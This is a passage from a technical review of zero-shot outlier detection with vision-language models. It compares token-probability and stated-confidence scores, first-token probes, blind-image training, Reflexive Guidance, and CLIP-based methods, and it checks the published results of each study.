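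A program can also reuse the computation for the image and prompt, which are the same for every name. If an average name has three tokens, a list of 200 then adds about 600 tokens per image, fewer than the 1,936 that InternVL2-76B needed to write its 201 confidence figures. The rejection probability and a single yes/no question about the whole list take even less computation, because they need only the logits for the first token of the answer.

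*G2D* (2026) uses CLIP to shorten the list of class names before a generative model chooses one, keeping more candidates when CLIP is less certain. The same shortlist could reduce the computation needed to score names. But *G2D* also forces every answer onto the shortlist. An outlier detector would have to drop that step, because it would give a caracal the name of some listed class.

Access to token probabilities is a more basic obstacle for commercial models. Dang and colleagues obtained them for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but many commercial interfaces return only text. Others may report probabilities for only the most likely tokens, which can leave out the rejection option when its probability is low.

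The first token may also be a poor guide to the answer. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) found that the option with the highest first-token probability often did not match the one a text model then chose, partly because replies began with words such as "Sure" or with a refusal. The mismatch remained even when the prompt required the reply to start with an option letter. In *Look at the Text* (2024), Gemma-7B scored 30.2% on a general knowledge test by its first token and 50.8% by its written answer, while Mistral-7B scored about 53% either way. Anyone using these scores should first check that the most probable option usually matches the written one.

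### Token probabilities and written confidence on the same questions

Dang and colleagues compared the two kinds of confidence in seven models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Here AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, rather than in-list images from outliers. The table gives the results, in percent, for four open models on MMBench and the harder, university-level MMMU-Pro.

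| Model | MMBench, token | MMBench, written | MMMU-Pro, token | MMMU-Pro, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 90.0 | 74.7 | 44.2 | 58.0 |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 89.2 | 56.7 | 31.6 | 77.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 88.9 | 72.9 | 50.3 | 70.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4 | 45.9 | 56.7 | 72.0 |

On MMBench, token probabilities are far better for all four and for GPT-4o (91.3% against 69.7%). Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which counted a reply without a usable confidence figure as 50 out of 100.

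On MMMU-Pro, the order is reversed. Dang and colleagues attribute the collapse of the token scores to the difficulty of the questions, but some of the results look wrong. They report the area under the precision-recall curve both raw and rescaled for chance, and each model's accuracy can be calculated from the two figures. By this method, InternVL2.5-4B answered 54% of MMMU-Pro correctly and the newer, larger InternVL3.5-8B only 29%. On AI2D, a test with four-option questions about diagrams, GPT-4o's accuracy comes out at 21%, worse than guessing, and its token AUROC is 52.8%. The program may have matched some tokens to the wrong options. If so, the poor token scores are weak evidence about the probabilities themselves.

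The MMBench result is encouraging for outlier detection because option probabilities ranked answers well in models whose written figures were nearly useless. But every MMBench question had a right answer among its options, so the result doesn't show how well the probabilities work when no option is right.

### A classifier trained on the first token

In *The First to Know*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used all the logits for the first token of a reply instead of just those for "yes" and "no". That token is often an uninformative word such as "The", but its 32,000 logits reflect what else the model might have written. The researchers trained a linear classifier, or probe, on these logits to predict whether the model should answer the question.

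The researchers tested seven open models on three tasks. The first used VizWiz, which contains photographs taken by blind people and their spoken questions about them, some of which the photograph cannot answer. They trained the probe on 20,523 labelled examples and tested it on 4,319. The second task combined harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench with safe ones the researchers generated. The third used deceptive questions, such as what the three cats are doing in a picture of two cats, which they generated with the published method for MAD-Bench. They trained the probe for this task on 200 examples.

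With LLaVA-1.5-7B and the original questions, the probe was right on 83.3% of VizWiz, 90.1% of the safety test and 92.4% of the deceptive-question test. Always predicting "answerable" would score about 68% on VizWiz. Accuracy fell gradually when the researchers trained the probe on the second, third or later tokens instead. They suggest that a model becomes more committed to its answer as it writes. The probe also worked well on the token that marks the end of the reply, but by then the model has already answered.

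The model's hidden states, its internal activity, held similar information. After about ten layers, a probe on them did about as well as or better than one on the first logits, though the last few layers were slightly worse. Log-probabilities worked nearly as well as logits, but ordinary probabilities did much worse. This suggests that small differences among very unlikely tokens matter, and an interface that reports only the most likely tokens would omit most of these differences.

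Zhao and colleagues then trained the same kind of classifier on features from CLIP, whose image encoder LLaVA uses. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Input to the classifier | VizWiz | MM-SafetyBench | MAD-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, image only | 80.0 | 85.7 | 49.8 |
| CLIP, question only | 71.6 | 95.8 | 92.1 |
| CLIP, image and question | 86.2 | 95.3 | 91.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, first-token logits | 90.1 | 97.0 | 97.2 |

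A classifier identified most of the deceptive questions without seeing the picture, even though a question is by definition deceptive only in relation to a picture. The researchers acknowledge that the datasets are probably biased. On VizWiz, the image alone gives an AUROC of 80%, perhaps because many photographs with unanswerable questions are blurred or badly framed. A clear photograph of a caracal would not provide that clue.

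The probe is also not a zero-shot detector, because it needs labelled examples of both kinds. It shows that the logits contain information about whether a question is answerable, but a user with only a list of names has no labelled outliers to train the probe on. Zhao and colleagues also used the first logits to classify ImageNet pictures. Using 16 labelled images per class raised accuracy from 57.1% to 67.6% for LLaVA and from 55.1% to 73.7% for InstructBLIP, but CLIP reached 76.2% without any such examples.

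Their untrained baseline is closer to the scores defined above. The researchers asked each model whether the question was answerable and read the probability of a particular answer token. On VizWiz, this score had an AUROC of 75.5% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with 90.2% for the probe with the same prompt. Across the seven models, the AUROC ranged from 45.2% to 79.8% for the untrained score and from 85.9% to 91.3% for the probe. The untrained score's AUROC for LLaVA also varied by task, from 44.0% on the safety test to 91.3% on the deceptive questions. A token score that works for one model and one question may therefore fail for another model or question.

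### Training with the image blacked out

A model can also answer confidently without making much use of the picture. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, address this with blind-image contrastive ranking. For each training question, they run the model once with the real image and once with a black one, and record the hidden state just before the reply begins. A small neural network learns to turn this state into a confidence between 0 and 1. If $c_{\text{real}}$ and $c_{\text{black}}$ are its confidences for the two versions, part of the training penalty for a correctly answered question is

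$$\max\bigl(0,\;\gamma-(c_{\text{real}}-c_{\text{black}})\bigr),$$

so the confidence with the real image has to exceed the other by at least $\gamma$. The black image plays a role only in training. In use, the method needs a single pass with the real image and can give a confidence before the model writes anything.

The researchers trained it on 20,000 questions from GQA, a collection of questions about photographs, and tested it on 30,514 questions from seven sources, including medical images, financial charts and POPE's questions about whether an object is present. They used five open models from different families: Gemma-3-27B, DeepSeek-VL2, InternVL3.5-14B, LLaVA-NeXT-13B and Qwen3-VL-8B. The table shows results for four of the eight methods they compared, as percentages averaged over the five models.

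| Method | Trained? | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind-image contrastive ranking | yes | 78.6 | 7.1 |
| Same kind of network, without the black images | yes | 76.6 | 9.3 |
| Model states its confidence in its answer | no | 65.6 | 27.5 |
| Probability of "true" when asked about its answer | no | 55.7 | 38.0 |

The black images add only about two points of AUROC over a similar network trained without them. Most of the advantage over the untrained methods comes from training on labelled answers.

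The last row, the probability of "true", matters most for zero-shot use. It was barely better than chance for every model, ranging from 52.7% to 59.5%, and did worse than written confidence. But in Dang and colleagues' MMBench test, the probability of the chosen option separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of about 90%. The two tests used different models and questions, and they also measured different quantities. Dang and colleagues used the probability of the answer itself, while the probability of "true" is the probability that the model labels as true an answer it has already written. For image outliers, this is a reason to try the rejection probability before asking a follow-up question.

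The black-image comparison is better suited to answers that the model could have guessed from the question alone. Most false acceptances are a different kind of error, which the comparison would not address even if it worked perfectly. When a model calls a caracal a cheetah, the picture has raised the probability of the wrong name, since a black image would hardly lead to the same answer.

### No direct test on image outliers

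No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured these three scores in generative models on a standard image outlier benchmark. Kim and colleagues used numbers written by the model throughout their main comparison. *Vision Also You Need* involves a generative model but compares its method only with CLIP-based scores, and *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) also uses a shared image-text space, as in CLIP. *OODBench* reports the accuracy of yes/no answers and gives no score that a user could threshold. The nearest test may be *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which uses the probability of each object word in a caption to find objects the model made up.

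The 200-class test would be a good place to try this first, since several of its models are open. InternVL2-76B gave nearly every image one of two scores, and its AUROC was 74.1%. The acceptance rates calculated earlier (93.8% of in-list images and 45.5% of outliers) imply that about 46% of pairs of an in-list image and an outlier were tied. Token probabilities could break those ties without changing any written answer. If they ranked the in-list image higher in 70% of the tied pairs, the AUROC would rise to about 83.4%, level with the OpenCLIP baseline. At 90%, it would be about 92.6%, higher than that of any model in the test. If they ordered the tied pairs at random, it would stay at 74.1%.

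## Letting the model name its own alternatives: Reflexive Guidance

With the single prompt, InternVL2-26B named in-list images very accurately but put nearly three-quarters of outliers into a listed class. The prompt offered 200 concrete class names and only one vague alternative, "none of these classes". Kim and colleagues therefore tried adding concrete alternatives, which they had the model generate from the image itself. They call the method Reflexive Guidance.

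### Two prompts for each image

One of the paper's examples is a photograph of a donut. The 200 names include "bagel" but not "donut", and the single prompt produced the answer "bagel".

Reflexive Guidance first uses a separate prompt to request 40 class names from the model, 20 that look similar to the image and 20 that look different or come from another domain. The prompt instructs the model not to suggest listed names or names that are very similar to one another. For the donut, the suggestions included "chocolate dipped donut". A program then deletes duplicates and any suggestion that exactly matches a listed name. If more than 40 names remain, it keeps a sample of 40; otherwise it keeps them all.

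The next prompt shows the image with up to 241 options: the 200 listed names, the 40 suggestions and the rejection option. As before, the model gives every option a confidence and chooses one. This time it chose "chocolate dipped donut". That name is not on the user's list, so the answer counts as a rejection, and would have even if the name had been wrong.

The membership score is still the largest softmax value of a listed class, but the suggestions now compete for a share. If $c_i$ are the confidences for the listed classes, $a_k$ those for the suggestions and $c_0$ the one for the rejection option, then

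$$S(x)=\max_i\frac{e^{c_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/\tau}+\sum_k e^{a_k/\tau}+e^{c_0/\tau}}.$$

Suppose a model gives "bagel" 80 and the rejection option 30. With a temperature of 1, the score is nearly 1. If "chocolate dipped donut" is then added to the options and gets 95, the score drops to nearly 0, even if the other two figures don't change.

Kim and colleagues do not test the similar and different names separately, but the 20 similar names probably provide most of the benefit. In the printed examples, GPT-4o's "different" names are almost the same household objects every time (umbrella, bicycle, electric fan, refrigerator), whether the picture shows a dog, a bird or a scaly surface. InternVL2-26B did not really follow the distinction. Its "different" names for a hammerhead shark included oyster, octopus and barracuda.

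The rejection option is still useful when no suggestion seems right. With the single prompt, GPT-4o called a yellowhammer a goldfinch. With Reflexive Guidance, it suggested 19 other birds, then chose "none of these classes". A yellowhammer is a bunting, and "bunting" was one of the suggestions, but GPT-4o's failure to choose it made no difference for detecting outliers.

### Most of the gain is on near outliers

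Kim and colleagues tested three models on the 5% sample, which has 400 in-list images and 3,770 outliers. The table gives percentages, and every column except the first covers only usable replies. "Outliers kept out" is the share of outliers that the model did not assign to a listed class.

| Model | Method | Usable replies | In-list accuracy | AUROC | FPR at 90% TPR | FPR at 95% TPR | Outliers kept out |
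|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-26B | Single prompt | 61.0 | 91.2 | 63.1 | 73.1 | 73.1 | 26.9 |
| InternVL2-26B | Reflexive Guidance | 86.1 | 93.5 | 93.2 | 10.2 | 10.3 | 89.1 |
| InternVL2-76B | Single prompt | 97.3 | 89.1 | 75.3 | 44.5 | 44.5 | 55.5 |
| InternVL2-76B | Reflexive Guidance | 95.8 | 90.9 | 90.6 | 8.9 | 64.4 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o | Single prompt | 87.6 | 90.6 | 89.9 | 15.6 | 19.3 | 83.9 |
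| GPT-4o | Reflexive Guidance | 79.6 | 91.6 | 94.6 | 4.0 | 25.7 | 96.0 |

InternVL2-26B went from the weakest of the three models to nearly level with GPT-4o. One of its published counts must be wrong, because if only 2,974 of its 3,592 usable replies were for outliers, the other 618 would be for in-list images, and the sample has only 400 of those. The 89.1% is still believable, since an FPR of about 10% implies almost the same share.

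The improvement is mostly on near outliers. On SSB-Hard, AUROC rose from 52.5% to 90.4% for InternVL2-26B, from 62.0% to 87.7% for InternVL2-76B and from 82.3% to 92.6% for GPT-4o. On iNaturalist, AUROC fell by about a point for each of the two stronger models, which had already done well there.

This is also the first result in which a generative model clearly beats the best zero-shot CLIP scores on the same 200 names. GPT-4o with Reflexive Guidance averages 94.7% on the two near sets, while CLIP ViT-L/14 with negative labels reached 88.8% in tests by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues. CLIP still scores higher on far outliers, at 98.1% against 96.6%. The comparison leaves out the fifth of the sample for which GPT-4o gave no usable reply.

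Some of the gain on near outliers may not reflect better detection, because some SSB-Hard pictures probably show a listed class. Reflexive Guidance gives the model names for whatever else is in the picture, so the model may choose one of those, and its wrong rejection would count as correct.

Even so, the jump for InternVL2-26B suggests why it did so badly before. Its weights and the pictures were the same, and the model itself supplied the new names, so it evidently recognized many outliers well enough to name something closer than any listed class. But it had rarely expressed this by choosing "none of these classes". That fits Kim and colleagues' view that the models avoid going outside the options they are given, whatever the reason.

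### Names suggested without the picture

Adding 40 options to the list might help by itself, whatever the names are. Kim and colleagues partly control for this with a method based on *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). They gave GPT-4o the 200 class names without any image, and it suggested 20 similar and 20 different names. InternVL2-26B then used the same 40 names for every image. The names included lynx, walrus and even caracal, along with motorcycle, windmill and typewriter.

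In the control, AUROC rose only from 63.1% to 65.9%, compared with 93.2% for Reflexive Guidance. Kim and colleagues say that their second prompt differs from the single prompt only in the added names, but the version they print has one sample answer where the single prompt has two. The control used the same one-answer format and gained little, so the change of format cannot account for much of InternVL2-26B's improvement.

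Kim and colleagues conclude that suggestions need to come from the image. The result supports this, but the fixed list's 40 names could resemble only a small part of the outliers in five varied collections, whereas Reflexive Guidance supplies up to 40 new names for each image. Cao and colleagues asked for 500 names in most of their experiments. Kim and colleagues also ran the control only on InternVL2-26B, so it is unknown how much a fixed list would have helped GPT-4o.

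### A few in-list images decide the false positive rate

The method raised the two stronger models' FPR at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-list images, from 19.3% to 25.7% for GPT-4o and from 44.5% to 64.4% for InternVL2-76B. At the 90% threshold, it lowered FPR steeply for both.

The threshold depends on the lowest-scoring five per cent of in-list images, which is 20 out of 400, or fewer after unusable replies are excluded. GPT-4o has about 312 in-list images left, so its threshold is roughly the sixteenth-lowest score. The scores of a few photographs therefore determine how many of some 3,000 outliers pass.

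The scores of InternVL2-76B are again nearly all-or-nothing, so we can work out what happened to its in-list images from the published accuracy and calibration error. The last two counts in the right-hand column are approximate.

| In-list images, InternVL2-76B | Single prompt | Reflexive Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Usable replies | 385 | 375 |
| Correct label | 343 | 341 |
| Wrong listed class | 23 | 6 |
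| Placed outside the list | 19 | 28 |

With the single prompt, the model accepted just over 95% of in-list images, barely meeting the target. With Reflexive Guidance, it accepted about 92.5%. Reaching 95% requires a threshold low enough to admit about ten more in-list images, but that threshold also admits about 2,000 outliers. At a 90% target, the threshold doesn't need to drop, and the FPR of 8.9% is the share of outliers that the model assigned to a listed class.

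A user who relies on the chosen label without setting a threshold would see a clear improvement. InternVL2-76B wrongly rejected nine more in-list images, but it gave far fewer in-list images the wrong listed label, and the number of outliers it accepted fell from 1,632 to 323. If in-list images and outliers were equally common, about 90% of the listed labels it assigned would be correct, up from 64%.

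### Poor labels or near-synonyms

Kim and colleagues attribute the errors on in-list images to the labels. A plant resembling a cactus fills most of a photograph labelled "bee". For another photograph, labelled "chimpanzee", GPT-4o suggested "toy ape" and "monkey figurine" and chose the latter with a confidence of 95, which is the better name if the object is a figurine. They argue that strong models suggest more suitable names than the official ones for a small number of such images, and that the higher FPR is therefore not a negative effect of their method.

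But the labels were equally poor when the models used the single prompt. Reflexive Guidance added up to 40 competing names for each image, and some of these overlap with the image's label. For a photograph labelled "grand piano", GPT-4o chose its own suggestion, "grand piano mechanism". For one labelled "wheelbarrow", it gave 90 to both "wheelbarrow" and "wheel", so the softmax halved the score for the correct label.

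The filter lets such names through because it removes only exact matches. It kept "chimpanzee toy" and "stuffed chimpanzee" as alternatives to "chimpanzee". The first prompt may make such names more likely. Under it, the model has to name things that look like the image without using any listed name. It can still give the right name for an outlier, but for an in-list image it has to give variants, parts and close relatives.

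Researchers working with CLIP have had the same problem. In *NegRefine*, a photograph of a daisy matches the extra name "blue-eyed african daisy" better than the listed name "daisy" (similarities of 0.348 and 0.319), and a photograph of a bee on a flower matches the flower better than the bee. *NegRefine* uses a language model to remove proper nouns and subcategories of listed classes from the extra names, and it changes the score for pictures that match several names. Together, these changes lowered the average FPR at 95% TPR from 34.5% to 30.1% on a list of 1,000 ImageNet names. In one experiment, Cao and colleagues had to discard suggestions with a text similarity above 85% to a listed name, because too many in-list images matched those suggestions.

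A comparison on identical images also suggests that the labels alone are not to blame. All three models gave usable replies with both methods for 1,430 images. On these, GPT-4o's FPR at 95% TPR rose from 19.5% to 36.6% and its accuracy fell from 93.9% to 92.2%. These accuracies are consistent with 168 and 165 correct answers out of 179 in-list images, a drop of only three. Even so, GPT-4o's small accuracy gain in the main table may come from the images that dropped out.

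InternVL2-76B placed about 7.5% of in-list images, or roughly 28 photographs, outside the list. At the rates of label error that Kisel and colleagues found in ImageNet, wrong labels could explain anywhere from about half of these cases to all of them. That is few enough photographs to check by eye, but Kim and colleagues print only selected examples and give no count. If most have poor labels, the benchmark needs correcting, but if most are ordinary pictures that the model matched to a near-synonym of the right label, the method needs a better filter and users would see the same errors in practice.

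A model does not always choose its own suggestion over a similar listed class, even when the suggestion is correct. GPT-4o suggested "boar" and "wild boar" for a photograph of a boar, then answered "pig", a listed class, with a confidence of 95.

### More unusable replies from GPT-4o

The share of GPT-4o's replies that were usable fell from 87.6% to 79.6%. Kim and colleagues do not explain why, but a two-stage method can fail at either stage, and some replies to the first prompt contained no suggestions because the model could not recognize the image.

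The effect was worst on in-list images. With Reflexive Guidance, GPT-4o gave no usable answer for about 88 of the 400, up from 26. If these count as errors, it correctly named a little over 70% of in-list images, down from 85%. InternVL2-76B's accuracy hardly changed, at about 85% with Reflexive Guidance and 86% without it.

For outliers, GPT-4o's improvement depends on how one counts the missing replies. Its false acceptance rate fell from 14.0% to 3.2% if they count as rejections, but only from 27.0% to 23.5% if they count as acceptances. InternVL2-76B's improvement is large either way, from 43–46% to 9–13%.

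The gains in AUROC do not depend on dropping difficult images. On the 1,430 shared images, AUROC rose from 64.6% to 93.2% for InternVL2-26B, from 74.8% to 90.6% for InternVL2-76B and from 88.6% to 93.9% for GPT-4o. A system built on GPT-4o would still need a way to handle the fifth of images for which the model returns no usable answer, such as falling back on the single prompt.

Reflexive Guidance needs modestly more computation than the single prompt. Kim and colleagues estimate 1.14 times as much for InternVL2-76B, assuming the system processes the image once and reuses the result. In their own GPT-4o runs they sent the image twice, and the bill for the sample rose from $73 to $107, a factor of 1.47.

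### Leaving the decision to CLIP

Reflexive Guidance has the generative model both propose the names and choose among them. Other researchers let a generative model propose and leave the scoring to CLIP. Cao and colleagues did this with text alone, asking GPT-3.5 for things that look like the listed classes. Their score subtracts a fraction of the best match among the suggestions from the best match on the list:

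$$S(x)=\max_{i\in\text{listed}}p_i(x)-\beta\max_{k\in\text{suggested}}p_k(x),$$

where $p$ is the softmax of CLIP's similarities over all the names and $\beta$ is usually 0.25. The suggestions need not be right. In one experiment GPT-3.5 proposed "submarine", and pictures of steam locomotives, which were outliers, matched it better than any listed name.

*Vision Also You Need* (January 2026) introduces MM-OOD, a method that adds pictures to the proposing step. For near outliers, LLaVA-1.5 receives the name and one typical photograph of each listed class and suggests look-alikes. These names were too close to the listed classes to help with far outliers. For those, the models first propose an unrelated name from text, an image generator draws it, and LLaVA-1.5 uses the drawing to suggest more names of that kind.

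The gains over text-only suggestion are small. For near outliers, with lists of 10 and 20 ImageNet classes, the average FPR at 95% TPR fell from 6.7% to 4.5%, and AUROC rose from 98.65% to 98.97%. For far outliers, with lists of birds, cars, food and pets, FPR fell from 1.65% to 1.43%, though the text-only names did slightly better on birds alone. With all 1,000 ImageNet names, FPR fell only from 59.1% to 58.3%.

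That last comparison uses a weak baseline. *Vision Also You Need* reran the text-only method with LLaVA-1.5, whereas Cao and colleagues reported an FPR of 30.1% for it with GPT-3.5 on the same list and outlier sets. They measured 42.8% for maximum concept matching, which uses no suggestions. The two studies' set-ups must differ, because their results differ even for methods that need no suggestions, but the figures give little reason to prefer MM-OOD on a long list.

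MM-OOD fixes its names before any test image arrives. Each new image therefore needs only CLIP, which keeps computation low, but the names cannot be adapted to that image. The near-outlier version also needs photographs of every listed class, so a user with only a list of names could not run it.

*ANTS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) partly tailors its alternative names to the images. It stores earlier test images that CLIP scored as likely outliers and has a generative model describe each in under eight words, for example as a boat on water under a cloudy sky. It also asks the model for look-alikes, but only of the listed classes that CLIP has been predicting most often. CLIP then scores new images against both sets of text, with weights that depend on whether the stored outliers seem near or far. Zhu and colleagues report that, with ImageNet as the list, this lowered FPR at 95% TPR by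 3.1 points on far outliers and 3.25 on near ones. The approach depends on having already stored outliers like the next one, so it suits a steady stream of similar images better than a single unusual photograph.

A 2022 method called ZOC also used new names for each image. A trained captioning model wrote the candidate names, and CLIP compared them with the list. Kim and colleagues nevertheless call their later study the first to generate helpful text from the image for this purpose. ZOC did poorly on long lists. In *NegRefine*'s tests with 1,000 names, its AUROC averaged 75.2%, compared with 86.0% for maximum concept matching, which uses no extra names.

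A stronger model such as GPT-4o might suggest better candidate names for an image, but none of these studies has CLIP score the image against such a model's suggestions together with the listed classes. Better names could reduce CLIP's errors. In Cao and colleagues' results on the lists of 10 and 20 classes, CLIP's average FPR at 95% TPR was 9.1% with GPT-3.5's suggestions and 0.2% with the outliers' real names.
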